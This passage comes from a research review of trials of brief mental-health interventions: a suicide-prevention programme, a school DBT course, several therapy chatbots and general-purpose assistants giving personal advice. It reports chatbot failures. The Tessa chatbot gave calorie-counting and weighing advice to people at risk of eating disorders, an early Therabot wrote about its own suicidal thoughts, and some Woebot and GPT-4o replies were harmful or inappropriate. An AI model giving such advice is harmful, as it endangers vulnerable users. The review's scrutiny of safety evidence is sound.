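About 39% of patients invited to the skills programme ever engaged with it, which could mean a single visit or a message to the coach. Only 12% were still involved after three months and 2% after nine. Care management attracted fewer people (31%) but kept more of them, with 17% still involved after nine months. If the skills invitations had no effect on people who ignored or refused them, the risk of self-harm among the 39% must have risen by about 2 percentage points to account for the whole increase. That would be a large effect for a few short videos and some messages, which is one reason to suspect that chance inflated the estimate.

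### Consent and safety checks in the suicide trial

The researchers randomised patients without asking them. They argued that a trial limited to volunteers couldn't show what happens when a health system contacts everyone at risk. People in the two intervention groups received the offer with a short description of the study and its potential risks, and could refuse. Those who didn't reply got up to three rounds of invitations. The usual-care group never knew about the trial.

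US rules allow researchers to skip consent only if a study adds no more than minimal risk. Simon and colleagues argued that theirs met this standard because the patients were already at high risk of suicide and the study only added an offer they could decline. They considered that the programmes might make some people worse, but reasoned that both derived from effective treatments and that nobody had to take part. If the main result is right, that reasoning failed for skills training. Fuller consent would not have solved this, because the researchers could not have warned patients about a harm that they themselves didn't expect.

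The safety checks had a flaw too. An ethics committee ruled that interim analyses could not use the outcomes of people who had actively refused an intervention. These people had the lowest rates of self-harm, so leaving them out made self-harm look more common in the intervention groups than it was. In the last interim check, the difference crossed the safety threshold. It fell below the threshold when the analysts included the refusers, and the independent safety board recommended continuing. Simon and Shortreed now recommend that such checks include everyone randomised.

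### Eight lessons for every pupil

WISE Teens was for whole year groups, whether or not the pupils had any problems. According to its registration, ANZCTR's *Building Resilience in Adolescence* (2016), the designers cut a 30-lesson DBT course for schools down to eight weekly lessons. Psychologists taught it in place of the usual health and physical education class. Pupils had two lessons on each of four topics (mindfulness, managing emotions, tolerating distress and dealing with other people) and were assigned homework practising the skills.

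Harvey, White and colleagues reported the results in *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (2023). Of the 1,071 pupils in the study, whose average age was 13.5, 563 took the course and 508 had their usual classes. Straight after the course, the pupils who had taken it were worse off than the control group on most measures. The largest differences were in anxiety, at 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.41), and depression, at 0.22 (0.08 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.28 means that about 61% of the pupils who took the course were more anxious than the average control pupil.

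The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools* lists smaller differences in managing emotions (0.19), awareness of emotions (0.12) and quality of life (0.11). In *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs*, Hedrih (2023) reports that depression became significantly worse in 13% of WISE Teens pupils and 7% of controls. Those percentages may not measure deterioration, because the psychologist Darby Saxbe, in *This Is Not the Way To Help Depressed Teens*, gives nearly the same ones (one in eight and one in 13) for pupils who appeared clinically depressed after the course, which would include some who were already depressed before it.

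Part of the gap came from pupils who failed to improve. Mad in America, a website that covers psychiatric research, reports that more than 10% of the control group got better at regulating their emotions, compared with just under 5% of those who took the course. So the lessons may have interfered with something many 13-year-olds would have learned anyway.

Six months later most of the differences had gone, but pupils who had taken WISE Teens still described worse relationships with their mothers (0.16) and fathers (0.17). Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals that start just above zero. In *These Teens Got Therapy. Then They Got Worse*, Khazan (2023) reports that Harvey thinks the pupils may have learned to stand up for themselves while their parents, who hadn't taken part in the course, didn't understand why. The last two lessons did cover asking for what you need. If Harvey is right,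 some of this friction might be worth accepting, but nobody had warned the families about it.

The study's biggest weakness is that the researchers did not allocate pupils at random. Each school put either Year 8 or Year 9 through the course, depending on its timetable, and used the other year as the control group, so one group was older than the other. The researchers adjusted for age, but they could not adjust for everything else that separates two year groups, such as stressful exams or a falling-out that spread through half the year group. Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens* (2024), a US government review, gave the study a low rating because the study had not shown that the groups were equivalent at the start. The WISE Teens study is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the suicide trial, even though its results look worse.

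Only about 30% of pupils regularly practised the skills at home. Those who practised more generally had better outcomes, straight after the course and six months later. The skills might work when people use them, or pupils who were already coping well or who liked the course may have been more likely to practise. The researchers did not record attendance, so it isn't clear how many lessons each pupil had.

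### Why the programmes might have done harm

The most discussed explanation is that such lessons make people dwell on distress that would otherwise have passed. In *Do no harm*, Foulkes and Stringaris (2023) suggest that school programmes may encourage pupils to ruminate. Pupils may also learn to label ordinary worry in clinical terms ("I have anxiety") and then avoid whatever worries them. Discussing these feelings in class could spread them, since teenagers are easily influenced by one another. Foulkes and Stringaris call this speculation. Their most direct evidence comes from interview studies in which some pupils said that focusing on negative thoughts made them more stressed and unhappy.

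This explanation fits WISE Teens reasonably well, although pupils' scores for emotional awareness fell. They should have risen if the course had simply made pupils more attentive to their feelings. The explanation fits the suicide trial poorly, because participants were already thinking about death on most days and used the programme alone.

The programmes may have taught too little of the therapy. Harvey's team suspected that pupils were not engaged enough and felt overwhelmed by a string of new skills they had no time to master. The psychologist Jessica Schleider, whom Khazan interviewed, compares the course to giving someone a couple of doses of an antibiotic to prevent a serious illness. Some longer versions have done better. *Preventing Emotional Dysregulation* describes a 22-week version of the same school course in Ireland that led to large falls in emotional symptoms, but that study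 had only 72 pupils, all girls.

A weak dose explains why a programme fails to help, but not why it does harm. Saxbe suggests that the lessons gave pupils enough information to notice a problem but too little to fix it. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes a similar suggestion from the suicide researchers, that dissatisfaction with such limited help led some patients to "become more discouraged". They based this on the finding that people who started a programme and left within three months had the highest rate of self-harm, according to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). But the same pattern appeared in the care management group, where the overall risk barely changed. People who give up on a programme early are probably in more trouble to begin with, so the pattern cannot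 show that disappointment harmed them.

Both programmes reached people who had not asked for help. The pupils did not opt in, and Khazan's experts point out that teenagers dislike adults telling them how to think. Simon believes that researchers should stop contacting a patient who finds the outreach unhelpful, but that they can't know this when they send messages without getting immediate feedback. Unrequested contact may well have contributed to the harm, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the care management group also received unrequested messages about suicide and its rate of self-harm was close to that of usual care. The people who refused had the lowest rate of all, although they may simply have needed help least.

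Finally, the same lesson may help some people and hurt others. The best evidence is a British trial of mindfulness lessons with more than 8,000 pupils in more than 80 schools. Depressive symptoms did not change on average. But Foulkes and Stringaris report that depression increased slightly among pupils who already had raised mental health symptoms, whom the lessons were most supposed to help, compared with similar pupils who had their usual social and emotional lessons.

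In the suicide trial, Simon and Shortreed checked whether the effect of skills training depended on how often patients had suicidal thoughts or on a statistical prediction of their risk, and found no clear difference either way. But the skills group had only 206 cases of self-harm, so they could have missed a moderate difference. In WISE Teens, boys did worse than girls on every measure except anxiety, according to Mad in America.

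### Harm in other school programmes

Other school programmes besides WISE Teens have had bad results. Foulkes and Stringaris cite a trial of a CBT-based course in which symptoms of anxiety and depression rose compared with ordinary lessons. They also cite a meta-analysis of anti-bullying programmes in which some programmes that taught CBT skills had the same effect. *Debate*, an article on what should replace universal school programmes, describes a review in which a third of the high-quality studies reported at least one negative outcome. About half of these outcomes appeared only in subgroups, such as younger or poorer pupils.

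Two-thirds of the good studies reported no harm, and some of the harm reported in the other third may be false alarms. Researchers in this field measure many outcomes and then split their samples into subgroups. If a programme has no effect and a study makes 16 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one will appear significantly harmful is 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or about 33%. The chance is lower when outcomes overlap, as real ones do, and it also depends on how many comparisons a study makes. The review therefore gives researchers good reason to look for harm, but it is poor evidence that a third of school programmes cause it.

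Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023), in *RE*, a published reply to Foulkes and Stringaris, agree that schools should avoid harming pupils but argue that universal programmes can reach young people who would otherwise go untreated. Most young people with a mental illness get no treatment, particularly in poorer countries, and there are too few specialists to change that soon. This is a strong argument if the programmes work, but their average benefits are tiny. *Debate* reports benefits of 0.07 standard deviations for depression and 0.09 for anxiety more than a year later. Foulkes and Stringaris accept that small benefits can matter across thousands of schools, but so can a small rate of harm. England has more than 3.5 million secondary pupils, so a universal course that made 1% of them worse would harm more than 35,000.

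None of this is evidence against DBT as a treatment for the people it was designed for. In an editorial on the suicide trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon wrote that the problem may have been how the researchers delivered the programmes, rather than the therapies behind them. Simon's team limited their conclusion to the brief versions they tested, and they still support identifying and helping people at risk.

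It seems that a method with good results in one group can do harm when someone dilutes it and gives it to large numbers of people who didn't ask for it. We can't tell from these studies which of those changes matters most, because both programmes made all of them at once. A trial could separate them by giving the short course only to people who ask for it, or the full therapy to people who don't. An AI assistant that responds to any mention of a bad week with a breathing exercise and a lesson on emotions would make all the same changes, so the success of DBT in clinics would be weak evidence that the assistant was safe.

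In their slides, Simon and Shortreed ask whether they skipped a step. Earlier trials had given intensive therapy to a few hundred motivated volunteers, but they went straight to offering brief online help to thousands of patients, most of whom never took it up. In a smaller intermediate trial, they could have asked patients how the messages were affecting them while they could still change the programme.

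## Trials of chatbots built for therapy

Companies and universities that build therapy chatbots have mostly taken the intermediate step that Simon and Shortreed think they skipped, by running fairly small trials with volunteers. In some trials, staff read the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. People who used the chatbots usually felt better afterward than people on a waiting list. The results are weaker where the comparison group had something else to use, such as a workbook or ChatGPT. Researchers have published very little about how many users got worse.

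A rule-based chatbot selects its replies from messages that people wrote in advance, so its designers can check everything it might send. A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose each reply. That allows a more natural conversation, but nobody can read all the possible replies beforehand.

### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a generative chatbot, since 2019. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the first version wrote about its own despair and suicidal thoughts, and the second always blamed users' problems on their parents. A team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist created simulated CBT sessions and used them to train the version that went to trial.

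*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 American adults recruited through online advertisements. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to get access to the app, while the other 104 waited eight weeks. The app prompted users every day for the first four weeks, and for the next four they could use it when they liked.

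The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder. They had reported the symptoms themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), although Dartmouth's press statement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, describes the participants as diagnosed patients. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that people in the eating-disorder group did not have an established disorder.

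After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. The difference of 3.5 points is large for a month of using a chatbot. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot, and scores in all three areas were still lower after eight weeks.

Dartmouth reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. In the first month, people on the waiting list improved more than two-fifths as much on depression as the Therabot group did.

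Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, says the results are comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. But no group in the trial was given outpatient therapy, so he is comparing Therabot users with people in other studies. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control group, and for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

The trial tested Therabot together with automated and human monitoring. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how a second model checked users' messages for signs of crisis. When it found any, the app displayed a flashing button for emergency services and crisis lines, and a member of staff called or texted the user. Therabot kept responding in the meantime, because Jacobson thought that ending the conversation might make things worse. Clinicians and researchers also reviewed the chatbot's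 replies and contacted the user if a reply was inappropriate.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected roughly one reply for every 2,000 messages, which seems low. The safety interventions are more concerning, since there was one for every seven users (though one user may account for several). At that rate, a service with a million similar users would need more than 140,000 interventions in a couple of months. Michael Heinz, the lead author, said after the trial that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

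### Kai

The Kai trial was almost five times as large and lasted longer. Kai is a generative chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from CBT, DBT and mindfulness, and checks in with users every morning and evening. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list.

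Anxiety, measured on the GAD-7, improved 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list and 2.17 points more than with group therapy. Depression improved 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. PTSD symptoms did not differ between the groups.

Since the two differences in anxiety are nearly identical, group therapy apparently did no better than waiting. A second paper shows why. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) give the average scores for 977 students, apparently from the same trial:

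| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression before | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai users but rose by about 1.2 points in both of the other groups, and that rise accounts for more than half of the difference between them and Kai. The chatbot may have kept students from getting worse, which would be a useful benefit, but readers who saw only the headline figure would probably think Kai users had improved more than they did.

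The result is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can beat therapy. Group therapy reduced depression by 1.25 points compared with waiting, but the groups had about 20 members and met for 90 minutes, which leaves less than five minutes per person. Students spent about 82 minutes a week with Kai and, going by average attendance, about 77 minutes a week in group sessions, so the amount of time doesn't explain the gap. But they could use Kai at the moment they felt anxious, and it adapted to each of them. Shoshani makes this point in the HCPLive interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, and says she would not describe the chatbot as better than therapy.

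She also suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough during a prolonged period of national stress. Stress could explain why anxiety rose in the comparison groups, but oddly, PTSD symptoms fell slightly in all three groups over the same 12 weeks. It is also odd that only 10% of the students on the waiting list who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more ended below 10, compared with 58% of Kai users. Regression to the mean usually brings down more high scorers than that, even without treatment.

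Students knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Those who had hoped for an app may have been disappointed by either alternative, which could have affected both comparison groups similarly.

Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot, and the university ran the study with the company. But an assistant with no connection to the company handled the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which group was which. The second paper describes the trial as preregistered, but gives a registration date of 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, so the evidence for lasting benefits is weaker than the evidence at 12 weeks.

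Like Therabot, Kai had human supervision. Software scanned messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the ones it flagged and could contact the student. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a human support team on call day and night but does not say how often the team had to act.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This could be a good sign if they had recovered and no longer needed a therapist. But most of the students who began with depression scores in the clinical range were still in that range after 12 weeks, and for them a chatbot that feels like enough help might delay more effective treatment.

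### Comparisons with a workbook and with ChatGPT

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can show whether it is better than nothing. To find out whether the conversation itself adds anything, researchers need to give the comparison group the same material in another form. Limbic Care's developers tested their generative CBT app this way in 540 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. For six weeks, 322 people had the app and 218 had a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. The developers later excluded 12 people in the workbook group who had found and used the app.

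People spent an average of 61 minutes on the app over the six weeks, compared with 16 minutes on the workbook, and opened the app more than twice as often. Yet symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups. PHQ-9 scores fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook, while GAD-7 scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook. These differences could easily be due to chance.

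It isn't clear that either version had much effect. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.6 points on the PHQ-9 in only four weeks, so the two groups here, which improved by about 3 points in six weeks, may have been recovering on their own. A third group given no materials would have shown whether they were.

The developers put more weight on a feature called guided sessions, in which the chatbot asks about a problem and recommends exercises to match. Anxiety fell faster among people who completed more of these sessions. But only 30% of app users completed any, and because they chose to, they may have been more motivated or already improving. When the developers compared these users with people who had read a fair amount of the workbook, depression and anxiety improved at similar rates in the two groups. The guided-session users did better only on a measure of how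 well people managed at work, at home and socially.

The same problem affects the finding that Kai users who sent more messages improved more. Lonely students used Kai for about twice as long as students who were not lonely, and their anxiety fell further. Heavier use may have produced the benefit, as Shoshani and colleagues suggest, but people also tend to keep using something that is helping them. In the Limbic trial, which assigned the more engaging version at random, nearly four times the use brought no extra relief on average.

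In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with ChatGPT. ChatMind guides users through sessions of solution-focused therapy, a short treatment that concentrates on finding small steps forward rather than analysing the problem. In the trial, 44 people used ChatMind, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. Both chatbot groups aimed for nine conversations in three weeks.

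Depression scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire improved in both groups compared with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on anything the researchers measured. Neither clearly improved anxiety or well-being, and a second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit, so the positive result depends on the PHQ-9. ChatGPT users were more likely to complete all nine conversations (62%, compared with 39% of ChatMind users), so people seem to have preferred ChatGPT or at least found it easier to keep up.

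This pilot was small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference between the chatbots. The researchers also recruited partly through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Any resulting bias should have favoured ChatMind, which makes its lack of an advantage a little more convincing. Neither this trial nor Limbic's found that the specialised product relieved symptoms better than a cheaper alternative, though it is too early to conclude that designing a chatbot for therapy is pointless. Much of the benefit may come from spending a few minutes on a problem several times a week, whatever tool people use.

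### Smaller trials and a year-long null result

Lumen is a coach that people talk to through a voice assistant. It teaches problem-solving treatment, in which the user defines a difficulty, lists possible solutions and tries one. *Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress* reports a pilot with 42 people who used Lumen and 21 on a waiting list. After 16 weeks, the Lumen group had improved by about half a standard deviation more on both depression and anxiety. With so few participants, a 95% confidence interval around that difference runs from roughly zero to one standard deviation, so the effect might be negligible or as large as Therabot's.

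A trial in London tested Wysa, another mental-health chatbot, with patients waiting for England's public talking-therapy service. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports that depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it over 12 weeks. But the trial screened 2,161 patients to get 76 participants and lost touch with 30 of them, so the result is too imprecise to show that Wysa doesn't work. The trial is more informative about demand, because only 99 of the 625 patients the researchers invited agreed to take part. Volunteers who answer an advertisement for a chatbot trial may be very different from the patients to whom a health service would offer a chatbot.

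The firmest null result comes from a trial with 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative chatbot about maternal health, and the other half got a children's book every month. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in JAMA Network Open. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, which measures depression (95% confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, which measures anxiety (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher).

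Those intervals exclude an average benefit as large as the 2 points in the Kai trial. The trial leaves open whether chatbots help people in distress, because participants only had to be pregnant or new parents, and people who start with few symptoms have little room to improve. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot of a similar design, found that its 30 participants had low scores at the start. A year is also long enough for an early benefit to fade. But if a company offers a chatbot to everyone, most of the people it reaches will resemble these parents more than Therabot's patients.

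Heavier users in the maternal trial slept longer but were also more anxious. Anxious parents may have turned to the chatbot more often, or using it may have made them more anxious, and the trial can't show which. In the Kai trial, heavier use was associated with a larger fall in anxiety.

In reviews that combine many trials, chatbots reduce depression more than anxiety on average. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of other reviews, cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations, with small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and overall well-being. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies and describes a similar pattern. In the earliest trial it discusses, students used a rule-based chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. Their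 depression improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Kai is an exception because its largest effect was on anxiety.

These averages combine very different products and comparisons. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* identified 23 studies of students, lasting from about a week to 16 weeks. Some tested rule-based chatbots and others generative ones, and the comparison groups ranged from waiting lists to other chatbots. Pooling them can show that chatbots in general tend to help for a short time, but not whether a particular product is safe, especially if it has changed since the trial.

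### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot intended to prevent eating disorders. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis designed it as a rule-based programme with CBT lessons written by specialists. They tested it with about 700 young American women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concern about weight and body shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group than in the waiting-list group, by about 0.2 standard deviations after three and six months.

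The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, then offered Tessa through its website. In the spring of 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its human helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice, which included counting calories, eating less than she burned each day and weighing herself every week. Advice like this can reinforce an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa within days.

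Maxwell used a later version of the chatbot than the one in the trial. Cass, the company that ran the software, told the American broadcaster NPR that it had upgraded the chatbot the year before, adding a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. NEDA said that nobody had consulted it about the change. Specialists could check every message in the trial version, but the upgraded chatbot could write new ones, so the trial results no longer applied to it.

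The audience had also changed. The researchers had recruited women at risk of an eating disorder, but anyone could open Tessa on a charity's website, including people who were already ill. Ordinary weight-loss advice that may be harmless for many adults was now going to the people most likely to be hurt by it. Even the original programme would have needed another test with these users.

A few months later, Woebot Health tried a similar change in its own product, but as part of a trial. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 81 adults were given a partly generative version of Woebot and 79 the rule-based version for two weeks. All the researchers worked for the company. A classifier kept any message that suggested a risk of harm from reaching the language model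 and offered the user helplines. Other software redirected off-topic messages, and a final check looked for banned words in each reply.

After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. But one reply that passed this review might still be the wrong message for someone worried about their drinking. When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, Woebot replied that a hangover can mean having had a good time and "creating memories".

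Users in the two groups were similarly satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot. The generative version was better at describing a user's problem back to them, and users accepted its description 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one. The company did not measure whether anyone's symptoms changed, so the trial is much more useful for checking what the software wrote than for finding out how it affected people. Even so, a trial like this would have given Tessa's operators a chance to catch the dieting advice before the public saw it.

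### What the trials report about harm

The table shows how researchers protected participants and what they published about harm. A dash means the published summary mentions no human backup.

| Chatbot | Comparison | Length | Participants and exclusions | Human backup | Published information on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder risk | Staff reviewed replies and contacted people at risk | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrected replies |
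| Kai | Group therapy, waiting list | 12 weeks | Distressed students; no psychosis, acute suicidality, current therapy or psychiatric medication | Clinicians reviewed flagged messages | Average scores, but no deterioration rates |
| Limbic Care | Workbook | 6 weeks | Adults with symptoms; no current therapy or reported risk of self-harm | No therapist; researchers checked weekly reports | Adverse events in each group |
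| ChatMind | ChatGPT, no chatbot | 3 weeks | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Automatic referral to helplines | No adverse events reported |
| Woebot (generative) | Rule-based Woebot | 2 weeks | Adults; no suicidal plans or recent attempts | Staff monitored for adverse events | No serious or device-related events; symptoms not measured |
| Lumen | Waiting list | 16 weeks | Adults with mild to moderate symptoms | – | Average scores |
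| Wysa | Continued wait for therapy | 12 weeks | Patients referred for talking therapy | – | Average scores |
| Maternal health chatbot | Monthly children's books | 12 months | Pregnant people and new parents from minority groups | – | Average scores; more pregnancy complications in one analysis |

The Kai and Limbic reports give no deterioration rate for each group, and neither do the published summaries of the other trials, so there are no figures to compare directly with the 5% and 12% to 13% from trials of psychotherapy for depression. If individual changes on the PHQ-9 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the group averages in the Therabot trial imply that roughly 2% of Therabot users and 6% of the waiting list got worse by 7 points or more. Those rates would be reassuring, but as with the estimates for psychotherapy, assuming a bell curve could hide a few people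 who were badly harmed.

Limbic's developers came closest to a useful comparison. Every week they asked both groups about any new problem with their physical or mental health, and 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one during the trial. This shows that the app did not cause a large rise in problems overall. But the question covered everything from falls to stress at work, and both groups reported so many unrelated problems that the total would hardly change if the app had upset a small number of people.

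They also left out of the symptom analysis nine people whose change in score was more than three standard deviations from the average change. Statisticians often do this to stop a few extreme values from distorting an average, but in a study of harm, the people with those values may matter most. Since the average participant improved by about 3 points on the PHQ-9, the rule would remove someone who got worse by roughly 10 points but keep someone who improved by up to about 15. The developers do not say whether the nine had improved or got worse.

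Among participants in the maternal trial who were pregnant when they joined, those with the chatbot reported more pregnancy complications than those without it. This possible sign of harm disappeared when the researchers analysed the data over time, and with so many outcomes to compare, one false positive is not surprising.

Several of the trials excluded people at risk of suicide, and some excluded anyone already in treatment. This sensibly protected participants from an untested product, but it also made low rates of harm more likely. Outside a trial, nobody screens users, and many people in severe distress already turn to AI, mostly without a clinician on call to phone them if the conversation goes badly.

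## Personal advice from general-purpose assistants

Many people who bring a personal problem to AI use the assistant they already have, such as ChatGPT or Claude, rather than a therapy chatbot. In a large UK trial, most people acted on an assistant's advice, but a few weeks later they were no better or worse off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. Even an assistant that simply agrees with people affects how they see their conflicts and relationships.

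### One conversation with GPT-4o

In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues had eight groups discuss a personal problem with GPT-4o and compared them with a ninth group that talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety and drew on CBT and goal-setting, whether the instructions called for concrete advice, and whether the model had access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers.

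Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who also received suggestions because GPT-4o gives them whatever the subject. Most people who get a suggestion from it seem to try it, and discussing a personal problem raises the share who do by about 16 percentage points.

People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. The researchers had GPT-4o grade the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice, in both the advice and hobby groups. Luettgau and colleagues take this to mean that developers need to build in safeguards rather than rely on users to be careful. That seems right, though high-stakes advice can also be good advice, such as seeing a doctor about a worrying symptom.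 The trial recorded whether people said they had followed the advice, and can't show whether following it was wise.

Of the three things the researchers varied, only access to personal details changed the share of people who followed the advice, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. The instructions that drew on CBT and goal-setting had no detectable effect on this share or on well-being. Apparently, telling a general-purpose model to use ideas from therapy was not enough to make one conversation an effective intervention.

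The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). The hobby group's mood had just risen from talking about something they enjoy, so this gap doesn't mean the advice conversations were harmful. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, which chance could easily explain.

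People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to begin with, or more willing to tell researchers what the researchers seem to want to hear.

### How many people got worse

The researchers also counted people who got worse, using two-question versions of the depression and anxiety questionnaires, the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, which each run from 0 to 6. They counted a rise of at least 2 points as reliable deterioration, and separately counted people who crossed from below 3, the usual clinical threshold, to 3 or above. About 6% to 8% of people got worse in every condition, with no detectable difference between conditions.

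That rate is higher than the 5% in trials of psychotherapy for depression, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questionnaires and the people differ. Someone counts as worse on the PHQ-2 if they go from "not at all" to "several days" on both questions, which one bad fortnight could easily cause. Most people in a general sample also start near the bottom of the scale, where scores have more room to rise than to fall.

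Roughly 140 people in the advice groups got worse after talking to an AI about their problems. Deterioration was about as common in the hobby group, which suggests that nearly all of the 140 would have got worse anyway. Without the hobby group, the researchers would have had no way to tell how many.

The comparison is less precise than the size of the trial suggests. With nine equal groups and about 5% of people missing at follow-up, the hobby group had about 245 people, of whom around 17 would have got worse. A 95% confidence interval around the difference would extend about 3 percentage points in each direction. The trial could easily have missed a 2-point excess in the share of people who got worse, which would be 20,000 people among a million users. Because the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, any harm from talking to it at all would have affected both groups and wouldn't have shown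 up in the difference between them.

The participants also had more protection than ordinary users. A second model filtered every reply and made GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the intercepted replies and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one such reply. These figures exclude any harmful advice that the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate at separating safe advice from clearly harmful advice, but it was trained on ratings from professionals who often disagreed with one another, so it may have missed harder cases.

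Other features of the trial limit how well its results apply to everyday use. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. The researchers warned them to treat it with caution and told them where to find mental-health support. They recruited from the general population, not from people in treatment or in crisis, and tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old. The trial is good evidence that one conversation with a filtered assistant does most people little good or harm, but weak evidence about the effects on someone who returns every night during a divorce.

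### Repeated advice from an assistant that knows the user

Everyday assistants increasingly store information about their users. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study. They asked participants to talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the participants. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions.

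Repeated use mattered more than what the model knew about the person. Over time, people in all three groups felt closer to the model, rated it as more competent and useful, and disclosed more to it. By the end, they also found it more acceptable to tell a chatbot intimate things or look to one for friendship.

Unlike in the UK trial, people were less receptive to advice from the personalised models after the first session, though the gap narrowed later. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems too familiar too soon. But at the first session, the model with a memory had no stored information, only an instruction to personalise, and people were still less receptive to its advice. The wording of the instructions may therefore explain more of the gap than the personal information does.

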